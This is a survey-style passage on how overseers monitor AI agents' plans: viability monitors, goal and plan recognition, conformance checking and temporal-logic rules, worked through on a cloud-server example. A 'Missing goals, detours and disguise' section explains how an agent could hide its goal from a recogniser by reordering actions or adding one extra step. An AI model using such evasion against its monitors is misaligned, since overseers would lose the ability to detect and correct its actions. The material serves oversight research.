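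The list of conditions also grows exponentially. Each nonempty set of remaining actions has its own condition, so a plan with *k* actions has 2^*k* − 1 conditions. For *k* = 15, that is 32,767, far fewer than the *k* · *k*!, or roughly 20 trillion, possible remaining sequences. Muise and colleagues still consider the list unwieldy beyond that point. The diagram can also grow exponentially in theory, even for a single sequence, although they never saw this happen.

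In another domain, some facts are true at the start, but an action in the plan can also make them true. At every step of the simulation, a random fact became false. On longer plans, the method that followed a single sequence almost never reached the goal, because its sequence placed the actions that could restore those facts too late. The partial-order method always reached the goal. A single sequence with all of those actions placed early would also have succeeded every time, but nothing in particular would lead a planner to choose it in advance.

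The remaining domain tests helpful random changes rather than harmful ones. A random fact became true at each step, and on the largest problem the partial-order method needed about a quarter as many actions as the sequence, because it could skip ahead in the plan.

Later work extends regression to facts that follow from other facts. For example, a server is reachable if it has an address, a route and a suitable firewall rule. The exact condition for such a fact can be a large formula with many alternatives. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) replaces this formula with one list of facts that is sufficient but not always necessary. If every fact on the list holds, the plan will work, assuming the model is right. The plan may still work when some of them don't hold, so a monitor that checks the list can raise false alarms.

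Little and Muise simulated plans in eight domains, changed one random fact partway through, and counted how often their monitor could confirm that some part of the plan still led to the goal. On the smallest problem in each domain, the rate ranged from 0.25% for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to 72% for a model of an electricity network. The reported rates average 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest, although Little and Muise summarise their results as success roughly half of the time.

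### Working out the orders during the run

A monitor can also skip the list and search for workable orders during the run. *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (Lima, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) does this for delivery robots. The method drops every ordering constraint that exists only because one action supplies a fact to another, and keeps those that prevent interference or fix how long an action takes. Before each step, a program simulates every order of the remaining actions from the current state, discards those that fail, and estimates the others' chances of success from the probabilities of the facts they need. The robot then starts on the order most likely to succeed. If it finds that a machine is probably already on, it skips the step of switching it on.

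The number of orders can grow as fast as *n*!, where *n* counts the starts and ends of actions, but in practice the remaining constraints ruled out most of them. On 160 generated problems with up to 128 such events, finding all valid orders took less than ten seconds per problem. That may be fast enough for a robot that takes fifteen seconds to load a machine, but it would delay a language model agent that makes a tool call every second or two. An overseer who only wants to know whether the plan is viable can stop at the first order that works.

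Lima and colleagues compared their method with one that replanned whenever something went wrong, running 39 simulated tasks ten times each. On tasks without deadlines, their method cut the average number of replans from 1.6 to 0.9 with two orders to deliver and from 2.0 to 0.9 with three. On tasks with deadlines, it cut the average from 2.9 to 0.7, but the robots finished only 91% of those tasks, compared with 97% for replanning, because the method's search sometimes used up the time the robots needed. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that the TPOPExec system also handles partial-order plans with timing.

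### Expectations for a policy

All of these monitors start from a plan, whereas Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila start from a policy, which in their work is a table that gives one action for each foreseen state. Actions can have several outcomes with known probabilities, so the same policy can produce many different runs.

The program first expands the policy into a tree of all the ways a run could go, following each uncertain outcome at most once per path so that loops end. It then regresses from the ends of the tree back to the start. Where the tree branches, it multiplies the weights of each branch's conditions by the probability of that outcome and adds them up. Every state ends up with a list of expected facts, each weighted by how likely the rest of the run is to depend on it.

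Suppose that starting the server fails one time in ten and destroys the subnet, after which the policy creates a new subnet and tries again. Just before R, the subnet and the authorised group have a weight of 1 because R always needs them. The network has a weight of 0.1 because it matters only if the agent has to create another subnet. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila raise an alarm when the weight on values that contradict the observed one exceeds 0.5, so the monitor would react to a missing authorisation but not to a missing network. The weights reflect only probability, so the overseer should set a lower threshold if losing the network would be disastrous in that one case out of ten.

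They tested this on an agent that had to build a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist set blocks on fire at random. The agent learned that a block was on fire only if its expectations covered that block. It failed in 13% of runs when its expectations were regressed from the goal. They attribute these failures to the risk of dropping a block. When they left out the goal and regressed only the preconditions of future actions, the agent failed almost every time. Its expectations no longer covered blocks already in the tower, so it didn't notice when one fell off or caught fire. An agent that checked only its next action and that action's effects did equally badly.

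This method doesn't carry over easily to trained agents. The size of the tree is polynomial in the number of states and transitions in the policy, but someone has to list those states first. For a small reinforcement learning agent in a simulator, a program could do this by querying the neural network in every state the agent can reach. A language model agent's next action depends on the whole conversation so far, and the number of possible conversations has no practical limit. The method also expects one action per state, so an agent that picks W or S at random would need an extra branch for each choice, with probabilities estimated from its past runs.

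### What the overseer has to know in advance

The conditions that regression produces are only as accurate as the description of the actions. If the cloud model listed "group" instead of "authorised group" among the needs of R, the condition for R would be {subnet, group}, and the monitor would always accept a server with an unauthorised group.

The overseer also has to find out which facts are true. Wilkins assumed that new information would reach SIPE as logical facts, which avoids having to extract them from raw data. But a cloud provider returns pages of settings, and someone has to write the code that decides whether they amount to an authorised group. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that gives each action a small true-or-false test of whether it had its expected effect, and replans if any action fails. The system doesn't translate the results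 back into the planner's facts, so it couldn't evaluate a regressed condition without further work.

All of these methods assume that the agent is following this particular plan, and working out which plan it is following is a separate problem. Suppose the agent uses the template T, which creates a subnet and an authorised group in one step. The frontier monitor flags T as an extra action and then flags R, because W and A never ran. The state-based monitor also flags T, since no condition leads to it, but accepts R because {subnet, authorised group} now holds. An agent with a completely different goal may also begin with V, S and A, and neither monitor will flag these actions.

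A plan can also stay viable while the agent does harm. For example, deleting another team's network would free a slot in the account, and the plan would still be viable.

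## Inferring goals and next steps from interleaved actions

An agent that has done V, S and A may be trying to get a server running, or it may be preparing a security group for another team. In the second case, its final action would be Z, which shares the authorised group with that team's account. Plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal and plan from the actions observed so far. The overseer lists the goals the agent might have, works out how well each one explains the actions, and uses the best explanations to predict the next step.

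In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen defined the problem as finding the smallest set of goals that accounts for every observed action. Their definition ignores that some goals are more common than others, and it can't use the absence of an action as evidence.

### A plan library and a random chooser

Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, start from how an agent carries out its plans. The overseer has a plan library, which lists the methods for reaching each goal and the steps of each method. Their example is a space station:

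| Goal | Method | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More power | generate | open panel 1, then start generator B |
| More power | save | open panel 2, then shut off experiments X1 and X2 in either order |
| More oxygen | generate | open panel 1, start generator B, then start the oxygen generator |
| More oxygen | save | open panel 3, then seal off the science module |
| Higher temperature | only one | check the temperature, then raise the thermostat |

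The model describes a run in three stages:

1. The agent adopts some of the goals and picks one method for each.
2. The frontiers of all the adopted plans together form the pending set.
3. The agent picks one pending step at random, with equal probabilities, updates the set and picks again.

The overseer recognises a plan by working backwards from the observed actions. For each combination of goals and methods that could have produced them, it multiplies the combination's prior probability by the probability of each action the agent picked.

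Suppose the agent opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. Only the temperature goal explains the check, so that goal has probability 1.0. Opening panel 1 could serve power, oxygen or both, and Goldman and colleagues report 0.66 for each. Their figures follow if each goal has a prior of one half and the methods for a goal are equally likely. Five explanations then remain, all of which include the temperature goal:

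| Power | Oxygen | Prior of this pair | Probability of the two picks | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| generate | not a goal | 1/8 | 1/2 · 1/2 | 34% |
| not a goal | generate | 1/8 | 1/2 · 1/2 | 34% |
| generate | generate | 1/16 | 1/2 · 1/2 | 17% |
| generate | save | 1/16 | 1/3 · 1/3 | 7.5% |
| save | generate | 1/16 | 1/3 · 1/3 | 7.5% |

Power is a goal in every row except the second, where its probability is 66%. The three goal probabilities add up to more than 1 because the agent can have several goals at once.

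The same table predicts the next action. Starting generator B and raising the thermostat each have a probability of 47%, and opening panel 2 or panel 3 accounts for the remaining 5%.

The conclusion that the temperature goal is certain depends on the library. Operators often glance at a reading for no particular reason, and if the library allows for this, a temperature check is much weaker evidence of that goal. The library needs the same allowance for tool-calling agents that list the existing networks before doing anything else.

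### Evidence from an action that has not happened

If the agent opens panel 1 and starts generator B, power and oxygen are equally likely goals, at 0.64 each. Suppose it then checks the temperature and raises the thermostat. Neither action serves either goal, but the probability of power rises to 0.74 and then 0.83, while the probability of oxygen falls to 0.48 and then 0.31. Oxygen becomes less likely because an agent with that goal would have had "start the oxygen generator" in its pending set both times, and this agent chose a different action each time.

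The same reasoning distinguishes the two cloud goals, assuming that the agent has exactly one of them and that both are equally likely beforehand. An agent that wants to share the group can only do V, S and A in that order, so this sequence has probability 1. An agent that wants a server picks S over W with probability 1/2, then A over W with probability 1/2, so the sequence has probability 1/4. After V, S and A, the shared group is four times as likely as the server, even though both plans permit these actions.

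This conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent picks actions at random. If a trained policy leaves W until after A in 99% of its server runs, the sequence V, S, A has a probability of 0.99 under the server goal, and the two goals are almost equally likely again. Goldman and colleagues point out that the assumption of uniform choice is easy to replace. An overseer could estimate the probabilities from the agent's past runs, or try to read the intended action from the network's activations.

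An overseer that can act in the account must also avoid counting its own actions as evidence of the agent's goals. In another example from Goldman and colleagues, one observed action leaves two goals with a probability of 0.67 each. If the agent then takes a step that only the first goal needs, the probability of the second drops to 0.33. If the recogniser takes that step on the agent's behalf, both stay at 0.67, but the actions that the step enables are added to the pending set.

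### How open orders multiply the explanations

Some older recognisers treated a run like a sentence and parsed it with a grammar. Goldman and colleagues object that unordered steps make such a grammar grow too quickly. If the grammar needs a separate rule for each permitted order, a plan with few ordering constraints soon needs millions of rules. The pending set avoids this because it stores only the steps that can come next.

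When the order of actions isn't fixed, it can be unclear which plan an action belongs to. Suppose an agent is setting up two servers in two networks, and the log contains only the action names V, V, W, S, where V creates a network, W a subnet and S a security group. If each plan had to follow the order VWSAR, S would have to belong to the network that already has a subnet, but if the order is open, it could belong to either. If ten later actions could each continue either plan, there would be up to 2^10 = 1,024 ways to divide them. Logging the call arguments as well would settle most of these cases, since creating a security group requires naming the network.

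Geib (2004), in *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, analysed how the number of explanations a complete recogniser must consider depends on the properties of its plan library. For some libraries this number grows exponentially, so the recogniser has to drop unlikely explanations and may drop the true one.

### Comparing costs with and without the observations

Someone has to write a plan library by hand, and it covers only the methods they thought of. In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner replaced the library with a planner, which needs only a description of the actions and a list of possible goals. Nelson and Cardona-Rivera (2020), in *Partial-Order, Partially-Seen Observations of Fluents or Actions for Plan Recognition as Planning*, describe the method and extend it. For each goal *G* and observed sequence *O*, the planner finds two costs:

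Δ(*G*) = *c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*)

Here *c*(*G*) is the minimum cost of a plan for *G*, and *c*(*G*, *O*) is the minimum cost of a plan for *G* that also contains the observed actions in their observed order. If Δ is zero, at least one lowest-cost plan for *G* contains all the observed actions in that order, so the goal stays on the list.

Suppose that each action costs 1 and that the agent might also want a database. Action D creates the database and requires only a subnet.

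| Goal | Cheapest plan | Cost | Δ after V, S | Δ after V, S, W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | V, S, W, A, R | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared group | V, S, A, Z | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Database | V, W, D | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After V, S and W, only the server remains. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 version is less strict and makes a goal less likely as the difference Δ grows. A simple way to do this is to weight each goal by e^(−Δ), which gives the server 58% and the other two 21% each.

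Open orders cause no trouble here. V, W, S gives the same differences as V, S, W because the server takes five actions either way. But an action that the agent keeps putting off gives the method no evidence. After V, S and A, the server and the shared group are tied at zero, whereas the shared group is four times as likely as the server under the pending-set model.

#### When the log leaves the order open

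The original method assumes that the overseer knows the order and every detail of the observed actions. Nelson and Cardona-Rivera drop both assumptions. They sort observations into ordered groups, unordered groups, and option groups, which list several possible readings of one observation. If W and S overlap in a log, they can form an unordered group. If the log shows that the agent authorised a security group but not which one, each candidate security group becomes a member of an option group.

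To enforce the groups during planning, the method gives each observed action a copy that also sets a marker. A copy can run only when the markers of all earlier groups are set, but copies in the same unordered group can run in any order. In an option group, running one copy blocks the rest.

Nelson and Cardona-Rivera tested this on planning problems after removing half of each plan. Their baseline discarded whatever the original method couldn't express, for example by keeping just one action from each unordered group. When the baseline left more than one goal, it returned 3.91 on average and the new method returned 2.51. The new method never returned more goals than the baseline, and they prove that it cannot. But it usually took longer. On block-stacking problems with half of the actions in unordered groups, the average time rose from 48 to 100 seconds.

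### Landmarks that every plan must pass

Running a planner twice per goal after every action is slow. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, do most of the computation in advance by finding each goal's landmarks. A fact landmark is a fact, or a combination of facts, that must be true at some point in every plan for the goal. An action landmark is an action that every such plan must include.

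The simplest score for a goal is the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. The server has five fact landmarks (network, subnet, group, authorised group and server), and the shared group has four. After V, S and A, the server scores 3/5 and the shared group 3/4. The order in which the agent achieved the landmarks doesn't affect the score. Pereira and colleagues also tried scores that took the expected order into account and found almost no advantage.

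Landmarks can also cover several methods at once. If the agent may use the template T instead of W, S and A, those three are no longer action landmarks. But every method still needs a subnet and an authorised group for the server, so those remain fact landmarks.

Pereira and colleagues use two refinements of the simple score. One calculates the share separately for each fact in the goal and averages the results. The other gives a landmark less weight if more goals share it, so that a landmark of one goal counts 1 and a landmark of two goals counts 1/2. They illustrate both with toy blocks that an agent can stack to spell RED, BED or SAD. The agent takes E off A and puts it on D:

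| Goal | Simple share | Averaged by fact | Weighted by rarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RED | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| BED | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SAD | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

All three scores correctly rank RED first. But both actions are just as useful for BED, since both words need E on top of D. RED leads because more of its landmarks were already true at the start. An overseer who used these scores in a half-finished account could likewise mistake a colleague's earlier work for evidence about the agent.

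If the log is complete and has no errors, the true goal always has the highest score by the end of the run, though other goals may tie with it. The proof excludes cases where one goal is part of another. For example, if "an authorised group" were also on the list of goals, it would score 3/3 after V, S and A, and the server would look less likely until the agent took further steps.

### Scoring actions against learned values

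All of these methods need a correct description of the actions. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this description with training in a simulator. For each candidate goal, their program learns a Q-function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

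The program then compares the observed states and actions with each Q-function in one of three ways. It can add up the values of the observed actions, measure how far the actions diverge from a policy derived from the values, or find the first action that policy assigns a probability of 0.1 or less.

Amado and colleagues used 210 problems with four similar goals each, from three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and moving across a grid. They trained each Q-function for only 500 episodes. Here are the average F-scores over runs in which the program observed between 10% and 100% of the steps:

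| Domain | Sum of values | Divergence from policy | First unlikely action | Ramírez and Geffner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Hanoi | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Grid | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The planner-based method rarely missed the true goal (recall was at least 0.92 in each domain), but it often returned several goals at once. Errors in the run changed the ranking of the learned methods. When the agent took two wrong steps and two more to get back, and the program had half of the run as input, the F-score in the blocks domain was 0.90 for the method that sums values and 0.40 for the method that measures divergence from the policy.

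A Q-function suits open orders because it covers every state, including those off the usual route. After V, a fully trained Q-function for the server goal gives W and S the same value, 72.9. But adding up the values has a flaw that appears when goals differ in length. Here are the values for the run V, S, W, A, R:

| Action | Server goal | Shared-group goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | 65.6 | 72.9 |
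| S | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| W | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| A | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| R | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Total | 409.5 | 414.9 |

The agent has started a server and shared nothing, yet the shared-group goal has the higher total because it takes fewer steps and so loses less to delay. Comparing each action with the best one available in the same state would fix this. The server run would then lose no points at any step, while the shared-group goal would lose 9 at W and 10 at R.

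#### From value tables to policy networks

Amado and colleagues stored the values in tables, which become huge when positions or movements are continuous. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) presents DRACO, which trains two neural networks per goal. The critic estimates how good a state is, and the actor outputs a policy. For each observed state, DRACO measures the distance between the agent's action and the action the actor would take. It averages these distances over the run and turns them into probabilities for the goals.

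Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO on a grid world presented as images and on a simulated robot arm reaching for coloured spheres. They generated the observed runs with a different learning algorithm from the one that trained DRACO. On the grid, DRACO, the value tables and the planner all scored perfectly when given at least half of the steps. With 10% of the steps, DRACO had an F-score of 1.0 on the two-goal problem, against 0.67 for the planner. On a map with lava, the planner scored higher, 0.87 against 0.60. DRACO's networks needed 8 MB of storage and under 14 minutes of training, while the tables needed 3.2 GB and more than 18 hours, though DRACO had the advantage of a graphics processor.

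Using a policy instead of values reintroduces the problem of habits. If the actor for the server goal has settled on doing W after V, an agent that does S instead appears to have a different goal.

Distances can also be misleading when the policy may choose either of two correct actions. One of DRACO's distances, the Z-score, treats actions as numbers and measures how many standard deviations the observed action is from the policy's average. Suppose the actions W, A and S have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the policy picks W and S equally often after V. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so both correct actions have a distance of 1. Action A, which the plan forbids at this point, has a distance of 0 and counts as a perfect match.

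### Language models as recognisers

A language model can be used for goal recognition without training for that particular task. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a formal description of the actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. Each model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the most likely goals and explain its reasoning. The problems came from four planning domains and had an average of about 14 candidate goals each.

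The table shows how often the recogniser's returned goals included the true one after it had observed different fractions of the run. The table also includes a landmark method for comparison.

| Recogniser | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals returned at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
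| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B outperformed the landmark method at 10% partly because it returned nearly four times as many goals. At 100%, it returned 1.3 goals on average and was almost as accurate as the landmark method. Qwen often returned no answer.

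GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, clearly beat GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's frontier model at the time. This surprising result may be due to the amount of reasoning, since GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 about 1,200. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't help a model choose the scores. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately and leave the opposite order for later work. Until someone tests it, the results don't show how well GPT-5.4 could do with more reasoning.

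Gusmão and colleagues looked more closely at the block-stacking problems and found explanations that contradicted the scores. The models attended less to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favor the first. In some answers, the models treated a gap in the observations as proof that the sequence was impossible. Nothing in the prompt indicated that actions might be missing, so an overseer could avoid some of these errors with better instructions.

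Landmarks took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 about 16, and GPT-OSS-20B about 100 or more on local hardware. A language model therefore adds little so far for an overseer with a formal model of the task. It may be more useful when there is no formal model, but these tests always supplied one.

### When two goals share their first actions

No recogniser can distinguish two goals using actions that fit both equally well. Nageris and colleagues measure this limit with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take on an optimal route before an observer can tell which goal it has. In their two-goal and three-goal grid problems, it is 6 steps out of 9.

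For the server and the shared group it is 3, but the order that the agent happens to choose decides how soon the difference shows:

| Order of the server run | First action that the shared group doesn't need | Actions left after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V, W, S, A, R | W, the second action | 3 |
| V, S, W, A, R | W, the third action | 2 |
| V, S, A, W, R | W, the fourth action | 1 |

The last order leaves the overseer only one action in which to stop an unauthorised server. When the plans share every action except the final one, the warning comes only as the agent takes that final action. The pending-set model can rate one goal as more likely before then, but only if the goals' plans offer the agent different choices along the way.

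The published accuracy figures don't measure how early in a run a recogniser can identify the goal. Amado et al., Nageris et al. and Gusmão et al. all simulated partial observation by deleting random steps from a finished run. Even when only 10% of the steps remain, they can include the last action, which often reveals the goal. An overseer watching a live run sees only the steps taken so far, so it could do much worse than these figures suggest.

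### Missing goals, detours and disguise

Most of these methods assume that the true goal is on the list of candidates. Nageris and colleagues explicitly assume that the list is complete, that no two goals overlap, and that the agent pursues exactly one. Because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, these methods assign a listed goal even to an agent pursuing an unlisted one, sometimes with high confidence. An overseer should therefore also check how well the most probable goal fits the agent's actions in absolute terms, and treat a poor fit as a warning.

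Assuming a single goal is a problem if the agent is pursuing a side goal along with its assigned task. A recogniser built on that assumption treats the extra actions as noise. The pending-set model allows several goals at once, so it handles this case better, provided the library contains the side goal.

Recognition by planning also assumes that the agent acts almost optimally by the overseer's measure of cost. If the template T is available, the lowest-cost plan for getting a server is V, T, R, with a cost of 3. An agent that has done V, W, S and A needs five actions in total, so Δ is 2 and the strict version of the method rejects the true goal. The agent may have good reasons to avoid the template, or it may never have learned to use it. DRACO's policies need not be optimal, as long as the agent's behavior resembles the policy for its own goal more than the policies for the others.

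No agent in these tests was trying to mislead the observer. Goldman and colleagues distinguish keyhole recognition, in which the observer watches normal behavior, from intended recognition, in which the agent acts so as to be understood. An agent that acts so as to be misunderstood fits neither description, and when the action order is open, it can hide its goal without taking extra steps. If it wants a server, it can choose V, S, A, W, R, which breaks no ordering constraint, and the pending-set model will assign the server a probability of only 20% after three actions.

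The agent can mislead the overseer more by taking one extra action. If it wants to share the group and creates an unneeded subnet straight after V, a pending-set model that allows only one goal and no idle actions will give the shared group a probability of zero. The cost comparison is more robust here. It would still give the shared group a difference of only 1, so an overseer who retains goals with small differences would keep it under consideration.

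## Checking runs against ordering rules

Developers who test an agent usually have a reference, a recorded or hand-written run that does the task correctly. The simplest check compares each new run with that reference. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes three ways to do this. An exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with no extras. An in-order match requires all of the reference's calls in the same order but allows extra calls anywhere. An any-order match requires all of the reference's calls in any order and also allows extras.

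ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, has the same three settings. LangChain, an open-source agent framework, has a strict mode, an unordered mode, and two more that check only which tools the agent called.

A developer with a plan can instead check each of its ordering constraints. This table shows all four methods applied to runs of the cloud task, with VSAWR as the reference. X is the action that wipes the security group's firewall rules.

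| Run | Correct? | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Constraints kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V, S, A, W, R | yes | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |
| V, W, S, A, R | yes | fail | fail | pass | 5 of 5 |
| V, W, A, S, R | no | fail | fail | pass | 4 of 5 |
| V, S, A, X, W, R | no | fail | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |

Exact match rejects the correct run VWSAR because it creates the subnet earlier than the reference does. Any-order match accepts VWASR, which tries to authorise a security group that doesn't exist yet. In-order match differs from exact match only in allowing extra calls, so the two give the same verdict on any run made up of exactly the reference's five calls. Only the constraint check gets the first three runs right, and it also reports the broken constraint, S before A. It misses the wiped firewall rules in the last run unless someone has added "X before A" to the plan.

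LangChain suggests using its strict mode when, for example, the agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. A single ordering constraint would express that requirement without fixing the order of the agent's other actions.

A developer could also keep several references and accept a run that matches any of them. The cloud task needs only three. *Traxgen*, a Python toolkit, can generate them from a workflow graph instead of having someone write them by hand. But two independent chains of ten actions each would need 184,756 references, and a developer who has the graph can check a run against its edges directly.

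### The cheapest correction

Conformance checking compares a recorded trace with a model of the permitted process and locates the deviations. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into three groups: rule checking, token replay and alignments. A count of broken constraints doesn't show how to repair a run.

In token replay, each finished action leaves a token for every action that has to wait for it, and an action uses up its tokens when it starts. In the run VWASR, A starts without the token from S, so one token is missing. S then leaves a token for A, but A has already started, so that token remains at the end.

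An alignment matches the run with the closest permitted order. It can match an action in both, skip an extra action in the run, or insert an action that the run lacks. Matches are free, and each skip or insertion costs 1 in the simplest scheme. Here is a cheapest alignment for VWASR:

| | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run | V | W | – | A | S | R |
| Permitted order | V | W | S | A | – | R |

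The cost is 2, one for inserting S before A and one for skipping the late S. Two other alignments also have a cost of 2. One inserts S before W instead, and the other leaves S in place and moves A after it. The alignment therefore shows that S and A are in the wrong order, but not whether S came too late or A too early.

All three correct orders have a distance of 0, because each run is compared with the closest permitted order, not a fixed reference. To find the alignment with the smallest distance, a program can search through pairs of a position in the run and a completed set. The cloud task has 6 × 8 = 48 such pairs, and the number grows quickly for looser plans.

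Rehse and colleagues turn the cost into a fitness score by dividing it by the worst possible cost and subtracting the result from 1. The worst alignment for VWASR skips all five actions and inserts five new ones, which costs 10. The actual cost is 2, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

This score doesn't measure harm. The run VWSRA, which authorises the group after starting the server, also scores 0.8. The run VWSR, which never authorises it, scores higher, at 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, because it needs only one insertion. An analyst can correct this by weighting the edits differently. If inserting A counted as 5 instead of 1, the late authorisation would score 0.86 and the missing one 0.62.

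### "A before R" as a formula

Some rules can't be written as a list of constraints between single actions, and for these the overseer can use temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold before, after or throughout a trace. The version that most agent tools build on is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. His traces never end. A run of an agent does, so the tools use a variant for finite traces, with operators such as these:

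| Formula | Holds at a given step if |
| --- | --- |
| always *p* | *p* holds at this step and every later one |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds at this step or a later one |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at some point from here on, and *p* holds at every step before that |
| *p* unless *q* | "*p* until *q*" holds, or *p* holds at every step to the end |

With ¬ for "not", "A before R" becomes **¬R unless A**. In words, the agent doesn't run the server unless it has authorised the group first. (Most papers write "unless" as W and call it weak until. The words avoid confusion with the action W.)

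The choice between "until" and "unless" matters when a run stops early. *¬R until A* requires the agent to authorise a group at some point, while *¬R unless A* allows it to give up after creating the network.

Two recent systems for language model agents include a ready-made rule for precedence, and they differ on this point. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, define Before(A, R) to mean that the first A comes earlier than the first R, and the rule fails if either is absent. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C whose Before rule requires an earlier A only if R occurs. Its Seq rule requires some A followed by some R. All of these versions accept the three correct orders of the cloud task and reject VWSRA, but they disagree on other runs:

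| Version | V, S, A | V, S | V, S, W, R, A, R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¬R unless A | holds | holds | fails |
| ¬R until A | holds | fails | fails |
| Before, AgentLTL | fails | fails | fails |
| Before, Agent-C | holds | holds | fails |
| Seq, Agent-C | fails | fails | holds |

In the last run, the agent starts one server too early and a second one correctly. Seq accepts the run because one correctly ordered pair is enough. A safety rule should normally use *¬R unless A* or Agent-C's Before, and a separate rule can require the agent to finish the task.

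"A before R" holds in all three linearizations of the cloud plan. "A before W", or *¬W unless A*, holds only in VSAWR. Someone who wrote rules from that reference alone could easily include "A before W", and the rule would then reject the other two correct orders. But the rule could also be a real requirement, if the company wants no subnet to exist alongside an unauthorised group. In that case the plan is too loose and should allow only VSAWR. The formula is the same in both cases, so a person has to decide which one applies.

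Formulas can also express rules that no single partial order can. For example, *always (if X, then ¬R unless A)* means that the wipe X must not fall between A and R, so after each wipe the agent has to authorise the group again before it starts a server. The formula allows any number of wipes and retries.

When a run involves several servers, a rule also has to compare the actions' arguments. A rule in Agent-C can require that the group a server uses was authorised earlier. AgentLTL can apply a rule separately to each value that appears in the trace, such as each group the agent created.

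### Rules that can fail before the run ends

A monitor that watches a live run can raise an alarm only once no continuation could satisfy the rule. If the agent starts the server (R) before doing A, it has broken *¬R unless A*, and nothing it does later can change that. But it can't break *eventually A* while the run continues, because it might still do A.

| Rule | Can fail during the run? | Can be settled as kept during the run? |
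| --- | --- | --- |
| ¬R unless A | yes, when R comes first | yes, when A comes first |
| eventually A | no | yes, when A occurs |
| never delete another team's network | yes, at the deletion | no |
| after every X, eventually A | no | no |

Elkoussy and Perez enforce only rules that can fail during the run and leave the rest for a check at the end. An overseer who needs an earlier warning can add a deadline. For example, the rule "A within three steps of S" fails as soon as the third step passes without A.

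Checking each rule separately can miss a conflict between them. Suppose the company requires that every new group eventually gets its authorisation, and also forbids changes to the firewall once a server is running. After V, S and W, the agent attempts R, which starts the server. R breaks neither rule immediately, but the agent could no longer satisfy both, because authorising the group would change the firewall. AgentLTL's published algorithm tests one rule at a time, so it would allow R. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, would reject R because it translates all the rules and the run so far into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any continuation satisfies all of them.

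### Verdicts when the log leaves the order open

All of these formulas assume a trace with a definite order. If two actions overlapped, or vector clocks show them as concurrent, the log fits several orders, and a rule can hold in some but not others. The monitor then needs two verdicts. A rule **holds in every order** if every sequence that fits the log satisfies it, and **holds in some order** if at least one does.

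If two sub-agents create the subnet and the security group at the same time, "S before W" holds in some possible orders but not in others, so the log is not enough to confirm or refute it. The same is true of "A before R" if the authorisation and the server start overlap. To be sure that no server started unprotected, an overseer should require "A before R" to hold in every possible order, but there is proof that the agent broke the rule only if it holds in none of them.

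If two rules each hold in every order, they also hold together in every order. The weaker verdict, that a rule holds in some order, doesn't always combine this way, since "S before W" and "W before S" can each hold in some order, but never in the same one.

Checking a rule about two single actions takes one comparison. "A before R" holds in every order consistent with the log if the log shows that A came first, and in at least one such order unless the log shows that R came first. Longer formulas take more work, and a program can translate each one into a small automaton whose state records the rule's status so far. *¬R unless A* needs three states: undecided, kept and broken. For each possible set of completed actions, the program then records which states the automaton could be in.

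For two sub-agents with ten actions each, this means at most 121 × 3 = 363 combinations. But the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with ten actions each can produce about 26 billion sets if they never exchange messages. For some rules, deciding whether any order satisfies them is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every log.

### Correct answers that fail the sequence check

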